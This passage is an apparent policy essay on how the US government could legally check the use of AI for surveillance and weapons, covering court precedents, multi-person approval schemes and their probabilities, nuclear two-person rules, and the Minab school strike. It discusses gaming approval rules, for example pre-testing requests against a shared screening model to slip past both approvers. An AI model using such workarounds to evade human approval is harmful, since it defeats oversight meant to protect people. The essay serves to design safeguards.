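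3. The exceptions are explicit. The House can impeach alone, for example, and the Senate can confirm appointments alone, but neither has a similar power to overrule an agency.
4. A legislative veto may be useful and efficient, but that doesn't make it constitutional.

Justice Byron White dissented in *Chadha* because he thought the ruling forced Congress either to write impossibly detailed laws or to hand broad power to the executive and lose control of it. His worry applies well to AI because Congress can't foresee most of its uses. The ruling also ended Congress's power to terminate a declared national emergency by a resolution that the president can't veto.

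The Court removed only the veto and left the rest of the statute in force, so the attorney general kept the power to suspend deportations and Congress lost its check. Likewise, if an AI law authorized a surveillance system subject to an unconstitutional veto, the executive might keep the system without the veto. Congress can guard against this by stating in the law that the authority to use the system ends if a court strikes down the check.

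*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) ruled out another check, which was to have an official who answers to Congress execute the law. A 1985 deficit-reduction law had the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calculate spending cuts that the president then had to order. Presidents appoint comptrollers general, but Congress can remove them by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty, though it had never done so. The Court thought this power alone made the comptroller general answerable to Congress, and that letting such an official execute the law would amount to a legislative veto. White dissented again, pointing out that a joint resolution goes to the president for signature, so Congress couldn't easily use it as a threat.

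### When a president acts against a statute

In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do it. Lawyers mostly remember Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories:

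- If Congress has authorized the action, the president has his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate, and he will usually win.
- If Congress has said nothing, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on circumstances more than on abstract theory.
- If Congress has forbidden the action, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and also denies Congress control over the subject.

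Truman lost because Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and had decided against it.

Presidents sometimes win in the last category. In 2015 the Court held that only the president can recognize foreign governments, and in *Slaughter* it treated the firing of subordinates the same way. As Sotomayor noted, Jackson's only example of a case from that category was *Humphrey's Executor*, which the president lost but would win under the majority's ruling.

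Under Jackson's scheme, congressional silence on government AI mostly helps the president. An agency that adopts a new surveillance system today may be acting in the "zone of twilight", but its legal case would be much weaker if a clear statute prohibited the system.

### Who could approve AI surveillance

Suppose Congress forbids federal agencies to use an AI system for domestic surveillance until someone outside the agency approves. No court has ruled on such a law, so the conclusions in this table are inferences from other cases. The last three rows cover ways to restrict the system without giving anyone the power to approve its use.

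| Rule | Verdict | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| A congressional committee must approve | Barred | *Chadha* |
| One chamber must approve | Barred | *Chadha* |
| A commission with tenure protection must approve | The tenure protection is probably barred | *Slaughter* |
| The comptroller general must approve | Barred | *Bowsher* |
| A judge must approve each target | Allowed | Fourth Amendment |
| A judge must approve the whole system | Doubtful | Limits on judicial power |
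| Two officers whom the president can fire must approve | Allowed, but doubtful if the president can't overrule them | *Slaughter* |
| A board with a quorum or supermajority rule must approve | Probably allowed | Congress's power over procedure |
| Statutory ban | Allowed | *Youngstown* |
| Funding condition | Allowed, with limits | Congress's control of spending |
| Report-and-wait period | Allowed | *Chadha* |

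**Congress.** A committee vote to approve an AI system would change what executive officials may lawfully do, even though neither the full Congress nor the president had acted. This is true even if, as a supporter might say, the committee only lifts a ban that Congress already enacted. A vote of both chambers has the same defect unless the measure goes to the president. O'Keefe's proposal for LawAI avoids the problem because Congress would approve each system by an ordinary law, though passing one takes far longer than a committee vote.

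In practice, committees have more influence than *Chadha* suggests. Congress has kept putting committee-approval clauses into spending laws. Presidents treat these clauses as having no legal force, but agencies often comply because the same committees decide next year's budget.

**An independent commission** could decide whether agencies may run a surveillance system, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire its members at will, because such decisions look much more like executing the law than helping Congress investigate. The commission itself would survive, because the Court usually strikes out only the invalid removal clause. A commission that only inspected the system and reported to Congress would have a better claim to protection from removal.

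Congress might try to add board members whom the president can't fire from their regular jobs. In the early republic, for example, the chief justice and the vice president both sat on the Sinking Fund Commission, which bought back government debt. But according to the *Slaughter* majority, the president could have removed them from the commission, though not from their main offices.

Under *Bowsher*, Congress can't make executive AI systems subject to approval by the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, but it can let the GAO inspect and criticize them. Forethought's proposal to give the GAO more capacity to examine classified AI should therefore be constitutional, as long as an unfavorable report doesn't automatically stop a system.

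**Judges** are the strongest keyholders, because presidents can't fire them and deciding whether the government may search somebody is ordinary judicial work. In 1972 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the executive needs a judge's prior approval to wiretap domestic groups for national security reasons. Congress built on this in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the secret surveillance court.

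Having judges approve a whole AI system is harder to defend. Federal judges decide concrete disputes and may not give the executive general advice, and reviewing a model before it has any target could come close to that. But section 702 of the same act offers a precedent. Under it, the surveillance court reviews the government's general rules for choosing foreign targets and handling data, but does not approve each target. In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected the objection that such review is advisory, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

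Congress can require signatures from two executive officers, such as the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The 1978 act already has a similar rule. Before the government asks the court for an order, the attorney general or a designated deputy must approve the application and a senior national security official must certify it. Such a rule is consistent with *Slaughter* as long as the president can fire both officials.

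That is also its weakness, since a president can replace an official who refuses. It still provides some check, because replacing an official takes time and attracts attention. It is less clear whether the president could sign in the official's place. Congress often assigns a decision to a named officer, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether presidents may then make it themselves. *Slaughter* strengthens the argument that they may.

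**A board with special voting rules.** The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can still impose quorum and supermajority rules. A quorum rule stops a board from acting with too few members, and a supermajority rule can force the president's party to win over a member of the minority party. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, but it hasn't upheld a voting rule meant to stop the president's own appointees from acting, so such a rule is only probably constitutional. The Service also warns that these rules may keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all, and some agencies have already lost their quorums.

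The wording of a board's voting rule affects whether the president can get around it by firing members. Suppose a board of five has at most three members from the president's party, and approval takes four votes, so at least one member from outside the party has to agree. The president then fires the two members from outside his party. If the law requires four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can approve anything unanimously, but if it requires four votes, they can't approve anything until the Senate confirms another member. Even the four-vote rule doesn't ensure independence, because the president needs only one new member who formally belongs to another party but reliably agrees with him.

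### Bans, funding and waiting periods

Congress can also restrict AI surveillance directly. A president who defied a ban would fall into Jackson's third category, and Congress has a strong claim to regulate what agencies do to people inside the United States. The president would have a stronger claim to exclusive power over military operations abroad, particularly if Congress tried to control tactics during a war it had authorized.

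A valid ban can still fail because nobody enforces it. After September 11, George W. Bush authorized warrantless surveillance that the 1978 act appeared to forbid, and the public learned of it only in December 2005. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court ruled that the plaintiffs couldn't challenge a later surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government was likely to monitor them. Unlike Chadha, who knew what the House had done to him, the target of an AI system may never find out that it was used on them. An AI surveillance ban would therefore work much better if it required the government to log its use of AI and to notify someone with the power to sue.

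Congress can put conditions on funding, such as forbidding agencies to spend money on a system that lacks a court order. Gorsuch names appropriations as one of the few tools Congress still has for influencing how presidents use delegated power. Annual funding also reduces the need for a veto-proof majority, because the money runs out by itself and the president then needs Congress to renew it. But Congress can't use funding to do something the Constitution forbids, such as making the money depend on a committee's approval or on a promise not to fire the official in charge.

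A report-and-wait rule is weaker but legally safer. The agency would send Congress a description of the system and wait, perhaps for 60 days, before using it. In *Chadha* the Court distinguished such rules from a legislative veto, because Congress can stop the action only by passing a law. The president can veto the bill, so the rule mainly gives Congress time to object and negotiate. The rule would face a stronger constitutional challenge if it had no exception for an attack that needed an immediate response.

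### Whether Congress can make AI refuse unlawful orders

The keyholders discussed so far are all human, but Congress could also require the AI itself to refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of existing laws and that the law impose duties on the agents directly. Earlier researchers tried to translate a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because leading models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

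*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and examines the proposal and explains its basis in the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Human agents have always had their own duty to follow the law. An AI agent would likewise have to refuse an illegal act, even one that would benefit the person it works for.

A shorter piece by the same authors in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and will break the law for them. It cites Sotomayor's hypothetical, from her dissent in the 2024 immunity case, of a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. A president could offer human commandos pardons to ease their fear of prosecution, but a pardon couldn't make a law-following system comply.

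There is a good case that Congress may require this. The president has a duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and *Slaughter* does not give him a right to have illegal orders obeyed. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Court rejected the idea that this duty implies a power to forbid the laws' execution. Military law already does not protect soldiers who carry out patently illegal orders. Congress also decides what equipment the government may buy. Even with this requirement, the president could still fire every human official and switch from one law-following model to another.

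The strongest objection is to letting an AI system decide what is unlawful. Under a February 2025 executive order, the president and the attorney general interpret the law authoritatively for the whole executive branch. A system that refused an order based on its own reading of the law would be using executive power against the president's wishes, which is what Roberts objected to in human officials. The president might be worse off than with a stubborn official, because the law would require every replacement model to behave the same way.

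This objection is weak when an order is obviously illegal, such as the assassination order in Sotomayor's hypothetical or an order to ignore a court judgment, but it is much stronger when lawyers reasonably disagree. Suppose Congress forbids a military use of AI and the president claims that the ban invades his power as commander in chief. Whether the designers make a model follow the statute or the Justice Department's opinion backing the president, they settle a constitutional dispute before any court has heard it.

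Congress would therefore have the best chance with a narrow rule that requires AI systems to refuse clearly illegal acts and refer doubtful ones to a named official or, where the law already provides for it, to a judge. It may also be wise not to give AI agents legal duties of their own. A system with its own duties starts to look like an officer of the United States, and the president's lawyers could then invoke *Slaughter*. A law that forbids agencies to buy or run systems without this safeguard would have much the same practical effect and give those lawyers fewer grounds for a challenge.

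## Requiring several officials to approve

Congress can probably require two executive officials to approve what a government AI system does, even though the president can fire either of them. How much of a check the second approval adds depends mostly on whether the two officials judge each request independently and on how many other people could approve it instead.

### From request to record

Suppose an officer wants a large group of armed drones to stop watching a border and attack a convoy. Under the joint authorization that Forethought suggests, the procedure would have six steps:

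1. The officer writes the request. It names the target, the area, the legal authority and an expiry time, and the software locks the text so that nobody can change it after others have signed. Approval of "operations in the border region" could cover almost anything, so the request has to be narrow.
2. The officer and the approvers prove who they are, for example with a physical token and a code. This shows that the right person sent the request, but not that the request is lawful or that the sender is acting freely.
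3. Each approver looks at the evidence. An approver who sees only the requester's summary can judge whether the story makes sense, but not whether it is true. To do more, approvers need the underlying images or documents, the AI system's recommendation and any objections from lawyers.
4. Each approver answers yes or no, preferably before seeing anyone else's answer. A major who has just seen a general's yes will find it harder to say no.
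5. The system acts once it has enough valid approvals. Cryptography can enforce this. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it, while fewer reveal nothing. The lock is useless, though, if an administrator can replace the software that checks it.
6. The system records what happened. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4682, would require weapon systems to keep records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for a later review of whether an attack followed the rules. With joint authorization, it would also help to record what each approver saw and for how long.

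### How many have to agree

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) study the same problem with investment projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They ask how an organization's structure affects its chances of rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. In a hierarchy, as they define it, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any of several units can accept a project alone, so one unit may accept a project that another has rejected. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones. By these definitions, two generals of equal rank who must both sign form a hierarchy, while an agency where any of several supervisors can authorize a search is a polyarchy.

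Many rules fall in between and require k approvals from n people. If each person approves a given kind of request with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that the request passes is

If each of n officials independently approves with probability p, the probability that at least k of them approve is Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The formula adds up the chances of exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n.

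In an invented example, each reviewer approves 95% of legitimate requests and 20% of abusive ones. If two reviewers must both approve, 90.25% of legitimate requests pass (0.95 × 0.95), as do 4% of abusive ones (0.2 × 0.2). If two of three must approve, 10.4% of abusive requests pass: 9.6% with exactly two approvals (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and 0.8% with all three (0.2³). The last column of the table also accounts for response time, assuming each reviewer has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes.

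| Approvals needed | Legitimate requests approved | Abusive requests approved | Enough reviewers answer within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Both of two | 90.25% | 4% | 64% |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 36% | 96% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| All of three | 85.7% | 0.8% | 51.2% |

Requiring a second signature cuts wrongful approvals from 20% to 4%, but it nearly doubles wrongful refusals, from 5% to 9.75%. Requiring approval from two of three officials makes both errors less common than with a single official, because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome, but it takes up three people's time. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost, and work out the best committee size and how many members should have to agree. *The robustness of optimal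 organizational architectures* finds that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually not the best choice.

The best rule also depends on four other quantities: the share of requests that are abusive (q), the harm from one abusive act (H), the harm from blocking one legitimate act (B) and the harm from delay per legitimate request (D). Suppose q is 1%, or 10 of every 1,000 requests. A single official lets through about 2 of the 10 abusive requests and blocks about 50 legitimate ones. Requiring two signatures lets through 0.4 abusive requests on average and blocks about 97 legitimate ones. The second signature stops 1.6 more abuses but blocks 47 more legitimate acts, which is worthwhile only if H is at least about 29 times B, even before counting D.

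As the time column shows, a spare approver makes a timely decision more likely. Suppose two officials must both approve, and each has an 80% chance of answering in time. Raising that chance to 90% gets both answers in time 81% of the time. Keeping it at 80% and adding a third official, with any two able to approve, gets enough answers 89.6% of the time. A spare approver also helps when judgment is counted along with speed. If silence counts as refusal and slowness is unrelated to a request's merits, a legitimate request is approved within ten minutes 57.8% of the time when both of two officials must agree, 76% with one official, and 85.5% when two of three must agree.

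A determined requester can exploit a badly written rule. Letting any two of ten qualified officers approve is less strict than assigning two officers to each request, because a requester who can ask all ten will find two willing to approve an abusive request 62% of the time. A requester can also resubmit. An abusive request that has a 4% chance with one pair of reviewers has a 34% chance of passing at least once if the requester can try ten fresh pairs. So the rule should specify the approvers for each request, and anyone who sees a refused request later should be told of the refusal.

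### When approvers are not independent

The formula works only if the approvers' mistakes are unrelated, and in government they often won't be. (It also ignores diffusion of responsibility.)

Suppose two approvers have the same boss, and in half of all cases they give whatever answer the boss would give, while in the other half they judge independently. If the boss is as careful as they are, each still approves 20% of abusive requests. But the share of abusive requests that both approve rises from 4% to 12% (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4%), while the share of legitimate requests that both approve rises only from 90.25% to 92.6%. The more often they follow the boss, the closer the rule comes to having one official decide.

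Both approvers may say yes to nearly every abusive request from their boss, even if they are careful with everyone else's requests. An average across all requests hides this case, which matters most.

Belonging to the same party may affect officials' decisions on only some requests. Two officials from the president's party might disagree about a strike abroad but both approve surveillance of the opposition's campaign. Their record on routine requests would not reveal the problem. Picking approvers from rival parties makes such agreement less likely, though it also gives the opposition a way to obstruct.

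A shared AI adviser is harder to notice, because the approvers may never have met. Suppose both use the same model to screen requests, and it misses 20% of abusive ones. When the model misses the abuse, each approver says yes 60% of the time, and when it raises a warning, each says yes 10% of the time. Each approver then lets through 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of abusive requests, as before. But both approve 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 1% = 8% of them, twice the rate for independent reviewers. Testing the approvers one at a time would not reveal this increase. A requester who can try out drafts on the same model could submit only those it misses, and both approvers would then say yes 36% of the time.

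Giving the approvers models from different developers would help, as long as those models don't share blind spots. Choosing approvers from separate agencies would help too, and a private supplier might be more independent than either group of approvers. But the Pentagon is moving away from letting suppliers decide. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy in January 2026 requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

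### Nuclear weapons: one person decides, several carry it out

The US doesn't require a second person to agree with the decision to use nuclear weapons, although people often cite them as the model for joint authorization. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls the president "the sole authority" for their use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president needs no agreement from military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. The two-person rules apply lower down, to the people who handle and launch the weapons.

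*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a nuclear launch order travels from the president to the launch crews. The president identifies himself to a command center, probably the one in the Pentagon, with a code on a card called the "biscuit". The center turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with the codes in the message. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs four people and takes about 15 minutes to prepare. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order, and nobody can recall them after that.

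The crews check that the order is genuine. They don't see the evidence behind it, so they can't judge whether it is wise and have little basis for judging whether it is lawful. Lawyers review the prepared strike options long beforehand, and service members must refuse illegal orders. But the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. In the drone example, a similar rule would stop a hacker or a rogue lieutenant, but it wouldn't stop a commander with a valid code from giving an order for a bad reason.

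Even the crews' power to refuse is limited. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and a crew votes to launch by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews, or six officers, refuse. If every crew were as likely to refuse as to obey, the k-of-n formula gives an 81% chance that at least two would vote to launch.

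Rules for handling nuclear weapons are stricter about who may form a pair. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present for any task. Both must be certified as reliable and know the task well enough to notice quickly if the other does something wrong, and they have a duty to stop it. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and the guards who control entry can't pair with someone inside. People may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon's security, but an exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

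The Defense Department's 2024 instruction also bars people with access to Sigma 14 information from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department category of secrets about ways someone might deliberately set off a weapon without permission. The equivalent rule for government AI would bar engineers who know how to bypass the approval software from serving as approvers.

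The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the basic problem the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always be available when the president validly orders their use, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy may be tempted to strike first. But they must never be used accidentally or without authorization. Feaver told a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that measures that help meet one requirement can make it harder to meet the other. Giving lower-ranking commanders the power to launch makes it harder to disable the arsenal with a first strike, but raises the risk that one of them launches without permission. The k-of-n formula involves the same tradeoff, since requiring more approvals helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use, while letting more people give them helps ensure that a valid order can be carried out.

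Feaver also warns of a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds, which their superiors may not know about or may misunderstand. An agency that requires three signatures for every AI query could easily end up with staff sharing passwords. Feaver wants reforms that give the president and his advisers more time to think, as long as they don't make the arsenal unusable in a crisis.

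The time available to seek approval depends on whether the military or the president starts the conversation. If an attack is coming, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide, and the Congressional Research Service finds agreement that this is too short to seek anyone's approval. If the president contacts the military unprompted, there is no such deadline. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers should then ask for more information and bring in senior advisers. The delay from requiring a second approver would do far less harm in this case. Feaver mentions a proposal to have additional cabinet officials certify launch orders in some circumstances, though he advises great caution before Congress legislates any particular fix.

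Officials have occasionally improvised such a check. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about Richard Nixon's behavior and told military officials to seek approval from him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Schlesinger had no formal veto, so his instruction would have worked only if officers had chosen to follow it. General Mark Milley, the president's top military adviser in 2021, had no formal veto either. In a memorandum that year, he described himself as part of the "chain of communication" for nuclear orders but not of the chain of command.

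US policy also requires people to stay involved in nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a provision of the 2025 defense authorization act under which AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

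These statements rule out a fully automatic launch but leave open how many people must take part and whether any may refuse. The nuclear powers also haven't agreed on what AI tools may do in nuclear operations. One model could summarize the warning data for the president and every adviser on the call without obviously breaking the policy, and they might then all make the same mistake.

### Europe's two-person check on biometric matches

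The EU's AI Act has a joint authorization rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, paragraph 5, whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They check whether the AI is right, whereas the crews in the nuclear system mainly check that an order is genuine.

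The rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments are most likely to detain somebody over a false match in these areas. The Act as a whole doesn't cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 73*, which explains the rule, allows the two people to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. It says that their checks shouldn't cause unnecessary delay and that an automatic log entry for each can be enough. These terms make the rule easy to follow, but they leave the independence of the two people mostly to whoever uses the system. Two careful people may also both accept a false match, because the system picks out someone who looks like the person in the footage. Showing the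 second reviewer several similar faces, without marking the system's choice, would test the match better than asking for another signature on the same pair of photographs.

The requirement is not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A government agency could therefore keep using an older, unchanged system for almost four more years before this rule requires a second person to confirm its matches.

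## What joint approval does to responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility can weaken joint approval because each approver may take less care and outsiders may be unable to tell whom to blame. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Even a complete record of who signed doesn't ensure that anyone read the file, and approvers who read it carefully still can't be held to account if they leave no record.

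Hamilton had both problems in mind when he wrote that plurality destroys responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the second the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejects the two usual answers because blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole group includes the people who objected. He would ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. Investigators can often answer these questions if they have the records.

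### Experiments on groups and care

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when their own choice may not matter. The figures here come from an earlier version by Falk and Szech (2017). In Bonn, 124 people each chose alone between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. Another 128 chose in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Anyone who chose the money got €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. (Laboratories would otherwise have killed all these mice, so the experiment saved some.)

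Of those deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% in groups. All the mice in the group condition died. The economists explain the difference with a model in which a person takes the money if u > p × c. Here u is the value of €10 to them, c is the strength of their moral objection to the killing, and p is their estimate of the chance that their own choice decides the outcome. For someone alone, p is 1. In a group, anyone who expects another member to take the money can put p near zero. The participants' stated beliefs fit the model. Of the 17 people who expected nobody else in their group to kill, only one chose to.

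Most of the extra deaths came from the voting rule, though, rather than from weaker scruples. If group members had behaved as people do alone, at least one of the eight would have chosen to kill in 99.3% of groups (1 − 0.54⁸). If the rule had required all eight to agree, the mice would have died in only 0.2% of groups (0.46⁸), given the same behavior. The experiment didn't test that rule, and people might behave differently under it.

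People who approve an AI system's recommendations can defer to the machine as well as to each other. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes flight simulator experiments on this bias, in which an automated aid told students when to respond to events. The students knew that the aid sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

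In one experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid still helped overall, because it was usually right. In another, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. Telling people they must verify the instructions didn't help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Skitka and her co-authors' *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports the same pattern.

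If two people had each independently missed events at that average rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. A second person could therefore have helped a lot, but adding one made no difference. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do and only the pilot could press the buttons. But many second approvers in government are also busy with other work.

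Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs, which offers a test outside the laboratory. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors. In 2021, Westbrook and colleagues published a study of nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children in an Australian hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required second check, but rarely did it independently. Usually the second nurse already knew what answer to expect, and these checks worked no better than a single one.

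Experiments in which two people jointly approve a recent AI model's recommendations are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns individuals. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes nurses who rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients. Compared with working without AI predictions, the nurses did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A second nurse who saw the same misleading prediction might well make the same mistake.

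### One yes or every yes

If any one of several officials can authorize a search, an official with doubts can excuse approving it by thinking that somebody else would approve it anyway. Falk and Szech call this "replacement logic". If everyone must agree, the excuse fails because a single refusal stops the search.

That rule gives officials a different excuse, that the others will catch any problem. Suppose a colleague refuses 80% of abusive requests. Careful reading then changes the outcome only for the 20% the colleague would have missed. It takes as long as it would for a sole approver but prevents only a fifth as much harm, so a busy official has a good reason to skim.

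Outsiders trying to assign responsibility also face different difficulties under each rule. When one approval is enough, they can easily identify who gave it, though that person can say any colleague would have done the same. When everyone must agree, everyone who signed could have stopped the action, but each can say they relied on the others. A wrongful refusal is easier to trace under this rule because one person's no is enough, and that may tempt a nervous official to approve. Under either rule, an investigator can't tell from the signatures who actually thought about the request.

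A second approver can still help even if each official takes less care. If one official alone would approve 20% of abusive requests, two officials whose mistakes are unrelated would let fewer through until each approved about 45% (0.447² ≈ 0.2), more than double the original error rate. But Skitka's pairs apparently lost the whole benefit, so an agency can't assume its officials' error rates will stay below that limit.

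### When more guards give less security

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire in three ways. Each new guard could be an insider working for the attackers. Guards could shirk because they expect others to act. And an organization that feels safer could take more risks. An agency that requires two signatures on military AI orders might likewise start allowing orders it would once have rejected as too dangerous.

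Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on how much people shirk. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards act independently.

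| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: minus 15 percent each | Bunn: minus 5 percent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, and the disagreement is about the third and later guards. Nobody had published data on which column is closest to reality, and Bunn points out that Sagan doesn't oppose hiring more guards. Larger forces can also be better at stopping insiders, because they have enough people to enforce a two-person rule. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't show how much real guards shirk. For AI approvals, the argument favors having few approvers and is a good reason to measure what each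 one adds.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting and command software, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

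The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that was once part of the base (The New York Times, 2026). The preliminary US inquiry reportedly attributed the mistake to outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency (Just Security). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeated this. These accounts are compatible, since Maven could have recommended the site because it was working from the outdated coding.

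Intelligence officers should verify the agency's old data with fresh imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. In March nobody had said publicly who failed to do this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts in the targeting platform that repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

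Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The public still doesn't know the commanders' names or how many people had to agree. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

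Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, though Oman Observer says Claude does not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Even if both companies are right, a person may still have approved a bad recommendation without examining it.

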